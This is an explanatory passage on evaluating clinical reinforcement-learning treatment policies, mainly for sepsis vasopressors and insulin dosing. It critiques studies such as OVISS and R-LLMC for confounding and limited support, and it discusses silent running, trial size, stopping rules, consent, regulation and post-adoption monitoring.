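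In a study called OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues learned a rule for when to add vasopressin in septic shock, a narrower question than the AI Clinician study addressed. Patients with septic shock need a vasopressor to maintain their blood pressure, and guidelines recommend norepinephrine first. If the pressure stays too low, doctors may add vasopressin as a second drug, but they have little guidance on when to do so.

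They used 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to learn the rule and kept another 628 from the same hospitals for a first check. The main test used 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours after shock began, the rule gave a recommendation on whether to start vasopressin. It did not cover the dose or when to stop. The external patients received vasopressin much less often than the rule recommended:

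| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at the start (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Median blood lactate at the start (mmol per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The OVISS rule may use vasopressin so heavily partly because vasopressin was the only treatment its algorithm could recommend. Gottesman and colleagues found this effect in an algorithm that decided only when to put patients on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did because it had learned to identify patients who needed more care but could recommend only one treatment for them. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

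Using weighted importance sampling on the external data, the researchers estimated that the rule would earn an average of 31 more points of reward per patient than doctors did (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients, the estimated difference was 15 points (interval –48 to 129). The external result passes the statistical part of the safety test because its lower limit is well above zero, but it passes only for this reward.

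That reward is hard to interpret. The Bottom Line lists its parts as a penalty of 20 points for death and rewards of one point for each hour survived, three for an improving organ failure score, and one each for falling lactate, a recovery in blood pressure and a lower norepinephrine dose. About 41% of the external patients died in hospital. If the 31 points are on this scale, preventing all those deaths would avoid an average penalty of only about eight points per patient. The rest would have to come from extra hours survived and better measurements.

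The Bottom Line also notes that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns the same survival score as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, because death deducts 20 points (44 – 20 = 24). A slow recovery can even score higher than a quick one, because the researchers ended each record, and with it the hourly points, once a patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours.

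In a separate analysis of deaths, the researchers checked whether the doctor's action matched the rule in each hour, then compared deaths after adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If that ratio applied to a patient's whole stay, it would mean a death rate of about 36% instead of 41%. Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate rises above 4, were associated with higher odds of death than doctors' usual care.

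### Why matching the rule is not a trial

In OVISS, doctors' choices determined which patients received the new policy, rather than chance as in a randomised trial. The reasons for those choices may also have affected survival.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, not because the patient is recovering. Intensive-care records do not label these decisions to stop intensive treatment. How often doctors make them also varies by place. Studies have found that between 0% and 84% of patients who died in intensive care had life-sustaining treatment withdrawn.

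Suppose the rule recommends vasopressin for 1,000 patients and the drug has no effect on survival. Doctors give it to 300 of them, and 120 die (40%). Of the other 700, 640 receive full treatment without vasopressin, and 256 of them die, which is also 40%. The remaining 60 have moved to comfort care, and all of them die. Altogether, 316 of the 700 patients whose care did not match the rule have died, or 45%. The odds ratio is

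(120 / 180) / (316 / 384) = 0.81,

the same as in OVISS. Adjusting for recorded severity would remove some of this difference, because patients who move to comfort care are usually very sick. It could not remove all of it, and the variables that the researchers list for their model do not include goals of care.

Confounding by indication could also have hidden a benefit, if doctors started vasopressin early in patients who looked worse than their charts showed. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself help patients. The odds ratio combines these influences with any effect of the drug.

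Support is also a concern. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 of the patients who received it, but only 338 of them (14%) received it in the hour the rule first recommended it. If these counts all refer to the external patients, about 500 others never received vasopressin and never had it recommended, so care matched the rule throughout for about 850 of the 10,217 patients. That is a much larger share than 25 in 3,855, but most of the 850 never received vasopressin and so provide no evidence about giving it earlier. The hourly comparison of deaths uses more of the records because it also counts patients whose care matched the rule for only part of their stay.

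### How well OVISS survives its own checks

The researchers tested their result for confounding in several ways, including calculating an E-value of 1.46. This means that an unrecorded factor would need a risk ratio of at least 1.46 with both the treatment and the outcome to fully explain the result. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the upper end of the confidence interval. A factor that strong is easy to imagine in patients this sick.

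The analysis also included two checks for effects that should not exist. Whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour cannot depend on the rule, and there was no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). An arbitrary policy of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began showed no benefit (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). These results make some errors in the analysis less likely, but they would not reveal confounding by comfort care, which is unrelated to whether a patient dies in an odd or even hour.

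After further adjustment for hospital and intensive care unit characteristics, the odds ratio was 0.87 in the largest external group, 6,251 patients at 18 Pennsylvania hospitals. The interval ran from 0.75 to 1.01, so chance could explain the result. The researchers describe it as consistent with their main finding, which is in the same direction.

Other changes weakened the result further. Reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The result was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. There is no obviously correct discount factor, step length or reward weighting, and a doctor deciding whether to follow the rule would not want its benefit to depend on these choices.

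The Bottom Line adds some technical criticisms. The learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, could recommend treatments doctors had never tried in a given state, and the researchers added no penalty to discourage this. They also capped very large weights, which introduces bias, without stating how many they capped. They did not report how accurately their model predicted doctors' choices, although the weights depend on it. Some rewards were based on what happened several hours later, and the algorithm already accounts for future rewards, so it may have counted some improvements twice.

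The rule also lacked information that doctors use at the bedside, such as heart ultrasound and how quickly colour returns to pressed skin. The Bottom Line still favours testing a reinforcement learning policy in practice, with a human checking its decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their rule on new patients, and they call for randomised trials before doctors use it.

### What the vasopressin trials found

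Researchers had already tested vasopressin in randomised trials, including the Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST) and Vasopressin vs Norepinephrine as Initial Therapy in Septic Shock (VANISH). According to The Bottom Line, earlier trials found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems.

The trials did not test OVISS's rule, so these results do not refute it. Vasopressin could help when doctors start it at the right moment and do little on average otherwise. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a subgroup analysis of VASST in which patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more. This fits their rule, which tends to recommend starting early. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.10). If the drug worked equally well in both subgroups, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

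The kidney results are harder to reconcile with those of trials. In OVISS, the odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function were 53% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.47, 0.46 to 0.49). The researchers suggest that vasopressin may raise the filtering pressure in the kidneys. But for better timing to explain the result, it would have to make a drug that had little effect on the kidneys in trials halve these odds. Confounding is at least as plausible. For example, patients who move to comfort care, recover quickly or already have failing kidneys may receive different treatment for reasons that the records do not capture.

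### Recent studies of support and uncertainty

More recent work tries to prevent the support problem while building the policy. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* describes R-LLMC, a method in which a language model learns to imitate doctors' choices of fluids and vasopressors in MIMIC-III. For each decision, the language model generates eight proposals, and a second model trained on patient outcomes selects the one with the best predicted result. A separate language model then writes an explanation, which cannot affect the treatment.

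Drawing only eight proposals limits how far the policy can move from the imitation model, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not guarantee that enough similar patients received the chosen treatment. In the evaluation, they capped the ratio of treatment probabilities at 20 for each step, which introduces some bias.

On 500 held-out patients, the estimated gain over doctors was 0.214, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.300. The scale runs from –1 for death to +1 for survival, so one more survivor per hundred patients adds about 0.02, and a gain of 0.214 means about 11 fewer deaths per hundred. Of every hundred patients in this group, 15 died, so the policy would have to prevent about 70% of deaths. Even the lower limit implies a reduction of about 30%. For comparison, the two policies in NICE-SUGAR differed by 2.6 deaths per hundred patients. The estimate can be right only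 if poor choices of fluid and vasopressor doses caused most of the deaths, so the method has probably overestimated the policy's benefit.

The interval is also too narrow because the researchers resampled the test patients but kept their fitted models fixed, which leaves out uncertainty about the models. The policy also came out better under fitted Q-evaluation, but this adds little evidence because the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted models. The study also included 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, of whom 34% died. The researchers kept the proposal model unchanged there but refitted the other parts with local records, so they did not test the original policy in a new hospital.

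*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* draws more cautious conclusions. It compares three learned policies, all of which sensibly give more vasopressor when blood pressure is low. Their estimated values varied widely and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the records could not show which policy was best.

Tao and colleagues supplemented their estimates by asking eight intensive-care doctors to rate treatments without knowing whether they came from the new method or the original physicians. The doctors rated the new method's recommendations about 10% higher for safety and 9% higher for effectiveness. Such a review can catch dangerous recommendations, such as leaving the sickest patients untreated, but it cannot establish that more patients would survive. Many experts considered tight glucose control sensible before the NICE-SUGAR trial found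 that it increased deaths.

### The main studies compared

OVISS has the strongest evidence of the four policies in the table, mainly because its researchers tested it on thousands of patients from other hospitals. It still falls short of Thomas's standard because its lower bound applies to a reward that does not measure survival alone, and its result for deaths depends on assuming no serious confounding. Gottesman and colleagues built their policy to demonstrate the problems of evaluation, not to treat patients, so it is in the table for comparison.

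| Policy | Outcome | Confounding | Support | Lower bound | Independent test data | Prospective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician (2018) | Good: survival for 90 days | Weak: adjusts only for recorded causes | Doubtful: chooses from the full range of 25 treatments | Unconvincing: estimates conflicted in the 2026 comparison | Limited in the 2026 comparison: held-out patients from the same database | None: past records only |
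| Gottesman and colleagues' policy (2018) | Good: survival for 90 days | Weak: adjusts only for recorded causes | Very poor: 25 of 3,855 patients matched | None that is useful: estimates varied too much | Limited: held-out patients from the same database | None |
| OVISS (2025) | Mixed: composite reward for learning, hospital deaths for comparison | Several checks, but an E-value of only 1.46 | Limited: 14% of shared vasopressin starts in the same hour | Above zero for the reward; result for deaths sensitive to the method | Good: 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals | None in the study |
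| R-LLMC (2026) | Good: survival to the end of the hospital stay | Weak: adjusts only for recorded causes | Better by design, but not guaranteed | Above zero, but leaves out uncertainty about the models | Limited: 500 patients from the same database; parts refitted at a second hospital | None |

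## Testing the policy on patients and watching it after adoption

Past records cannot show how doctors would use a policy's advice. Doctors may reject it, follow it only when they already agree, or compromise by giving half the recommended dose. Zhao also warns of alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore prompts because they see so many. A rule like OVISS, which makes a recommendation every hour for up to five days, would produce 240 recommendations a day in a unit using it for ten patients.

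Suppose hospitals introduce the worked example's candidate policy as advice. Doctors would have chosen the recommended treatment in a quarter of decisions without it. If the advice persuades them in a third of the remaining decisions, they give the recommended treatment half the time. Only about one patient in four receives it at both decisions, so the estimated survival rate of 83% does not apply to the care most patients get.

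A new policy can also change the condition patients are in when later treatment decisions are made. If the first treatment it recommends works differently from the usual ones, more patients may reach the second decision in a condition that was rare in the records. The policy's advice for these patients may be unreliable even if it was accurate for past patients.

Hospitals can look for these problems in stages. They can first run the policy without showing its recommendations to doctors, then show the recommendations but leave the decisions to doctors, then run a randomised trial, and then use the policy more widely. Before each stage, researchers should decide what result would end that stage, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards.

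### Silent running

In silent running, or shadow mode, the software receives live data and makes recommendations that the treating doctors do not see. This stage tests whether the software handles late laboratory results and missing measurements, and whether its recommendations look safe for today's patients. It cannot show whether the policy saves lives, because everyone still gets the usual care.

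Live data can also expose faults that the training and test records share. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes a timing error that Tang and colleagues found in most reinforcement learning papers on sepsis from the past decade, including their own. As with the four-hour averages discussed earlier, an algorithm can use later events to predict earlier ones, and testing it on records prepared the same way does not reveal the error. In simulations, policies learned this way recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and did not reduce deaths. Correcting the error reduced simulated deaths by 8–10%. The later measurements do not yet exist at the bedside, so researchers could discover the error by comparing the software's live inputs with its training data.

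The AI Clinician went through a stage like this. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes an observational study in four intensive care units that aimed to confirm the software was reliable in operation. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to hide the results from duty doctors at first and show them in a second stage. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the researchers showed batches of patient data, without names, to off-duty doctors, who could therefore judge the recommendations without affecting anyone's treatment.

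In the worked example, doctors should still choose the candidate's treatment at about one decision in four. Over 400 decisions for 200 new patients, the observed share would usually be between 21% and 29%, given chance variation. A share of 15% would suggest that practice has changed or that the software is misreading the live data, and either would be a reason to stop and repeat the analysis.

Dangerous recommendations are another reason to stop, but a short study can miss them. If reviewers check 300 recommendations and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). With 5,000 patients a year and two decisions each, a 1% rate would mean 100 dangerous recommendations a year.

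### Advice with a doctor deciding

In the next stage, doctors see the recommendations and decide what to do. The second AI Clinician study, XP2, runs the software in real time at the bedside. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, doctors say each time whether the suggested dose seems appropriate, too high or too low, and whether they will change their prescription because of it. They also say whether they would step in if a machine were about to give that dose automatically, which helps to separate doses they merely would not have chosen from doses they would prevent. The answers measure doctors' opinions, not whether patients do better.

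Researchers in Shanghai put an insulin policy through a similar series of tests. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, which they developed from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. They trained the policy using a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. They also trained it to imitate doctors, to keep its doses within a reasonable range.

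The first test compared RL-DITR with 15 doctors on the records of 40 patients, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. RL-DITR's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. RL-DITR was then installed in a hospital, where specialists judged its plans for 20 current patients. At a second review, at least two weeks after the first, the specialists adopted 77.5% of the plans, a higher share than at the first review.

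Finally, 16 patients received insulin guided by RL-DITR for five days. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (200 to 155 milligrams per decilitre), and the share of time they spent in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. Doctors adopted 90% of its recommendations, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial showed that doctors could use the system, but it had no control group. The patients were in hospital because their glucose was poorly controlled, and they would probably have improved under doctors' care without the system. The safety result is also weak. If the true risk of severe hypoglycaemia were 17%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 16 patients.

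A high adoption rate may mean that the advice is good or that doctors have stopped checking it. Researchers can test whether doctors are still checking by including some deliberately wrong doses in a simulation and counting how many of the errors doctors catch. The advice stage should stop if doctors often miss these errors, if they override many recommendations for safety reasons, or if serious side effects exceed a limit set in advance. If doctors ignore the advice, a large trial would waste patients' time.

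### Why a trial can start before the policy is proven

The candidate policy in the worked example failed the test for routine use because the lower confidence bound on its survival rate was 78%, below the baseline of 80%. It could still be worth testing in a trial, because its estimated survival rate is 83% and the records are consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or a serious loss.

Benjamin Freedman, a bioethicist, introduced the term *clinical equipoise* in 1987 for genuine disagreement or uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. A doctor who suspects that the candidate is better can still enter patients in a trial if informed colleagues reasonably disagree. If each doctor had to be perfectly undecided, trials would be almost impossible, because the people who develop a treatment usually believe in it.

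Researchers have no good reason to try an opaque policy on patients if nobody has examined it closely enough to have an opinion, because that kind of ignorance does not amount to equipoise. They should first show that the records support a comparison, that the estimate holds up under reasonable checks for confounding, and that experienced doctors find no obvious danger. A policy that recommends no treatment for the sickest patients would fail the doctors' review, however high its estimated value.

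A trial can start with less proof than routine use because it limits the harm a bad policy can do. Suppose the candidate's true survival rate is 78%. Giving it to 3,700 patients in a trial would cause about 75 extra deaths if nobody stopped the trial early, while routine use would cause 100 every year until the policy was withdrawn. If the true rate is 83%, the same trial would provide the evidence for adopting a policy that saves 150 lives a year. Patients can also refuse to take part in a trial, and people outside the research team monitor the results.

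### Asking for consent

Whether patients need to give consent depends partly on the stage of testing. Silent running does not change treatment, and ethics committees often waive consent for research on existing records. Wang and colleagues had such a waiver for their work on past records but obtained written consent for the bedside study and the feasibility trial.

In a trial, chance determines whether a patient's doctor sees the software's advice, and the purpose is partly to help future patients. Patients should know this before they agree to take part, even if the software only advises. They should also know that a computer learned the policy from past cases, what the main risks are and whether their doctor can overrule it. Some people argue that advisory software doesn't require consent because doctors consult books and colleagues without asking permission, which is reasonable for an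 established tool.

Patients with sepsis are often too ill to consent to a trial. A relative or other legal representative may be able to consent for them, but waiting for one can delay urgent treatment. US rules allow some emergency research without prior consent if the condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research could directly benefit the patients. Researchers must also consult the community and set up an independent monitoring committee. A trial for a disease that 80% of patients survive under current practice might not qualify, because the existing treatment may count as satisfactory.

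### How many patients the trial needs

Suppose researchers want to show that survival under the candidate is less than three percentage points below survival under current practice. They choose a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, which is stricter than the 5% used for the records. They also want 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of success if the two policies are equally good. The number of patients needed in each group is

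*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [*p*₁(1 – *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 – *p*₂)] / *m*²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the survival rates and *m* is the margin. The values 1.96 and 1.28 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 2.5% error and the 90% power. With 80% survival in both groups,

*n* = 10.5 × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.03² ≈ 3,700.

The whole trial needs about 7,500 patients. If half of the 5,000 patients a year took part, enrolment would take three years.

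The margin is squared, so a wider one makes the trial much smaller:

| Margin (percentage points) | Patients in each group | Extra deaths a year within the margin, among 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,600 | 50 |
| 2 | 8,400 | 100 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 150 |
| 5 | 1,350 | 250 |
| 10 | 340 | 500 |

Widening the margin from three points to five would let the researchers enroll about 4,800 fewer patients, but the policy they accept could then cause 100 more deaths a year than the three-point margin allows. The three-point margin is already lenient. The candidate would pass if 79% of its patients survived and 80% of those under current practice did, because the lower confidence limit for the difference would be about –2.8 points.

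The worked example has used a margin of zero until now. If the two policies were equally good, a trial with that margin would fail 97.5% of the time, however many patients took part. But if the candidate's true survival rate is 83%, about 3,500 patients in each group would give a 90% chance of showing that it is no worse than current practice. A trial of 3,700 per group is therefore large enough to test both the three-point margin and a margin of zero. Researchers can test the three-point margin first and, if the candidate passes, test the margin of zero without increasing the overall risk of error. Only passing the second test would meet the standard of being at least as good as current practice.

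Doctors who ignore the advice make this kind of trial easier to pass. Suppose the candidate policy would lower survival to 76% if doctors always followed it. With a three-point margin, it would have about a 0.1% chance of passing. If doctors followed it for only half of the patients assigned to it, survival among all those assigned would be about 78%, and the chance of passing would rise to 18%. Hospitals might then encourage doctors to follow the policy more closely, which would cause more deaths than the trial suggested. Researchers should report how often doctors followed the advice and limit their conclusions to that level of use.

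Doctors may also learn from the software and apply what they learn to patients in the control group. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole hospitals, but patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. If differences between hospitals account for 1% of the variation in survival and each hospital contributes 100 patients, the trial needs twice as many patients, or about 74 hospitals in each group.

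### When to stop the trial

Researchers should stop the trial early if the policy is clearly causing harm, but checking the results repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. Five equally spaced checks, each at the 2.5% level, would raise that chance to about 7%, so researchers need to plan the checks and the stopping limits together.

The trial in the worked example could have one planned check halfway through, after about 1,870 patients in each group. It might stop for harm if survival under the candidate policy is at least 2.6 percentage points lower, which is about 48 extra deaths. It might stop for benefit only if survival is at least 3.9 points higher. The stricter limit for benefit makes sense because a lucky early result could lead every hospital to adopt the policy.

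These limits would catch a very bad policy but could miss a moderately bad one. The trial would stop halfway about 96% of the time if the candidate's true survival rate were 75%, but only about a third of the time if it were 78%. The researchers may therefore want to monitor other serious events, such as severe hypoglycaemia or a dangerous fall in blood pressure, for an earlier warning.

An independent monitoring board, but not the researchers, should see the results by group during the trial. The team that built the policy has a reason to hope early deaths were bad luck, and doctors who knew the interim results might change how they treat or enrol patients. The board needs people who understand the disease, the statistics and the software, because a cluster of deaths could come from a software fault that affects only some patients. It should be able to pause the trial for such a fault without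 waiting for the results to cross a statistical limit.

### Randomised trials of insulin advice

The best evidence so far that AI-based dosing advice can match doctors in a randomised trial comes from a study of insulin, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China to one of two groups. For five days, 75 patients received doses that an AI system called iNCDSS recommended and doctors reviewed on their morning rounds, while 74 received doses chosen by senior specialists. The researchers describe the system as machine learning and do not call it reinforcement learning.

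Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range and those in the control group 73.6%. The adjusted difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of –2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had set the largest acceptable loss at six points, or almost an hour and a half a day, so the system passed. The trial did not show that the system was at least as good as the specialists, because a loss of 2.7 points, or about 40 minutes a day, remained plausible. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

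Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the study mostly tested the system's own doses. It gives little evidence of whether doctors would catch a bad recommendation. The main result came from a continuous glucose monitor. Patients could not see its readings, and doctors did not use them to choose doses. Three of the study's authors chose the doses for the control group, so those doses may differ from what ordinary specialists would choose.

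The trial could be small because every patient provides a time-in-range measurement and the researchers allowed a fairly wide margin. With their assumed standard deviation of 12 points, 80% power requires about 63 patients per group before allowing for dropouts. A trial comparing deaths needs thousands of patients because most survive under either policy. However, time in range is only a proxy outcome. Better glucose control over five days does not show that patients live longer, and NICE-SUGAR found more deaths with tighter control.

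Other trials are consistent with this result. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a systematic review, describes a 2020 trial by Nimri and colleagues of 108 insulin pump users aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes. Over six months, an AI system that adjusted their doses was statistically non-inferior to doctors, and the AI group had fewer severe adverse events. The review notes that the researchers did not fully disclose how the algorithm worked.

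*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) found seven randomised trials in a search up to July 2026. None found an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but the trials were small and short and tested very different systems. In one, six adults used a fully automated system for a week and their usual devices for a week. The system's control program was a small neural network that imitated an earlier algorithm, so the trial did not test whether a program can learn better dosing from patient records.

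Even when an idea has been widely tested, a particular policy based on it may have had no outcome trial. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, developed a policy called GLUCOSE from intensive-care records. They asked doctors to recommend insulin doses for 20 past patients and compared these with the policy's doses. GLUCOSE's doses were closer to reference doses provided by two endocrinologists than the doses the patients had received, and a blinded panel rated them as highly as those of senior doctors, or higher. But nobody received insulin under the policy, so the study did not test its effect on patient outcomes.

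Estimates from records also need to be treated with caution. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and chose the one with the best lower confidence limit among their internal test patients. Its estimated advantage over doctors was 1.29 points of reward in that group but only 0.39 among patients from other hospitals. Differences between hospitals may explain part of the drop, but choosing the best of 200 models on the test patients would also inflate the first estimate.

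### No trial has yet shown fewer deaths

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have shown that a treatment policy learned from past records lowers mortality. The insulin trials measured glucose, and the sepsis policies have no results from randomised trials. Evidence is also scarce outside dosing. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few AI models have been both put into use with doctors and evaluated for their effect on care.

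Other kinds of decision support have had more encouraging results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, includes a US study by Dean and colleagues of 6,848 patients with pneumonia. After adjustment, the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with the software. This suggests that software can affect survival when it fits into doctors' work, and that a trial with deaths as the outcome is feasible. But the software helps doctors apply pneumonia guidelines, so the study is not evidence that a computer can discover a better policy from old records.

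### What regulators ask for

A successful trial does not by itself allow a company to sell the software. The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, which adjust treatment automatically, recommends testing the sensor, algorithm and delivery mechanism as a complete system. The manufacturer needs to examine what happens when a sensor drifts, a tube blocks or a patient responds unusually. The device should switch to a safe fallback mode when it can no longer control treatment reliably, and staff must be able to notice the change and take over. The manufacturer can use simulated patients to support this testing if it shows that the simulation is credible for that purpose.

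Insulin devices have been automated in steps. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) describes an early roadmap beginning with pumps that stop insulin when glucose is low. Most current commercial systems adjust background insulin automatically but still rely on the patient to report meals. Much of the evidence for removing the need to report meals comes from simulations. In one study, the software took 40 minutes to detect a meal, and patients' glucose spent less time in the target range than when they reported meals.

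Learned policies raise a further problem because their developers may want to update them with new records. The new version could be worse than the one in the trial. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three things:

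- a description of each planned change;
- the methods and data for developing and testing it, with the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of its benefits and risks.

In the worked example, a plan might allow the manufacturer to refit the policy each year if the new version passes a fixed test on patients whose records it has not used before. The plan should also specify how hospitals will learn about the change and how they can restore the earlier version. A change from advising doctors to giving treatment automatically would go beyond such a plan and need a new review.

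In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in the highest risk class, class III, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. Closed-loop treatment systems can also fall into that class. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this kind of assessment, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but as of late 2026 these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Like the American plans, the Act allows changes without a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and they were part of the original assessment.

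### Watching outcomes after adoption

Even a good trial covers a limited number of hospitals and years. Wider use should start in a few hospitals and then spread to others, ideally in random order, so that researchers can compare hospitals that have adopted the policy with those still waiting. If early results contradict the trial, the remaining hospitals should not adopt it until someone has found out why.

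Hospitals then need a rule for recognising a problem. If the candidate's true survival rate is 83%, they should expect about 213 deaths among 1,250 patients each quarter. They could set an alarm at 246 deaths, which would go off by chance in fewer than one quarter in 100. If survival fell to 80%, the alarm would go off within two quarters about 86% of the time. Hospitals have to pool their results because each one has too few deaths to detect the change on its own.

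Some faults show up in the data sooner than in the number of deaths. Staff can check every day whether measurements are missing, whether a laboratory has changed its units and whether the software has started to recommend one treatment much more often. Staff also need to track how often doctors override the recommendations. A sudden rise may mean that doctors have noticed a problem, while a gradual fall may mean that they trust the policy more or check it less. Zhao recommends following outcomes for different groups of patients as well.

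### Returning to the old policy

An alarm based on deaths does not show why more patients are dying. Suppose survival under the candidate falls from 83% to 80% because patients are sicker this winter. Survival under the old policy might also have fallen, from 80% to 77%, in which case returning to it would lead to more deaths. If instead the candidate has become less effective, for example because bacteria have become resistant to the antibiotic it recommends, the old policy may now be better.

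The right response therefore depends on the evidence. A software fault that produces dangerous doses justifies switching the policy off everywhere at once. When the cause is unclear, hospitals could return to the old policy in half of the units, chosen at random, while they investigate. Detecting a three-point difference this way could take well over a year, so hospitals should also look for a direct explanation in the patients' charts.

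Hospitals can return to the old policy only if they still know what it was, and few will have written it down. Doctors may also lose practice at making the decisions themselves. Before adoption, a hospital should record how its doctors treat each kind of patient and name someone with the authority to switch the software off. After adoption, it should keep staff trained to work without the software.

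### How adoption changes the records

After adoption, new records contain much less information about the old policy. Suppose doctors now follow the candidate at 95% of decisions, up from 25%, and choose among the other treatments in the same proportions as before. A patient who receives other treatments at both decisions would have a weight of (0.75 / 0.05)² = 225 in an estimate of survival under the old policy. With 2,000 new records, the effective sample size would be only about 16. The estimate could also be biased, because doctors usually override a recommendation when something about the patient worries them.

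An update that learns from these records could also treat choices the software influenced as doctors' independent judgment. If doctors choose a treatment more often because the software recommends it, a method that stays close to recorded practice will favour that treatment even more. Hospitals should therefore record which version of the policy was running, what it recommended, whether the doctor saw the recommendation, what the patient received and, if the doctor disagreed, why.

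Keeping a small, randomly chosen group of patients on the old policy would preserve a fair comparison. But if that group were a tenth of the hospitals' 5,000 patients a year, and the candidate policy saved three more lives per hundred, about 15 more people would die each year. That would be hard to justify once a trial had convincingly shown the benefit. A better option is to randomise only where experts remain uncertain, such as between two treatments with similar estimated survival, and to ask for consent as in any other trial. The software can record the exact probability of each choice, so later analysts would not have to estimate it from doctors' behaviour.
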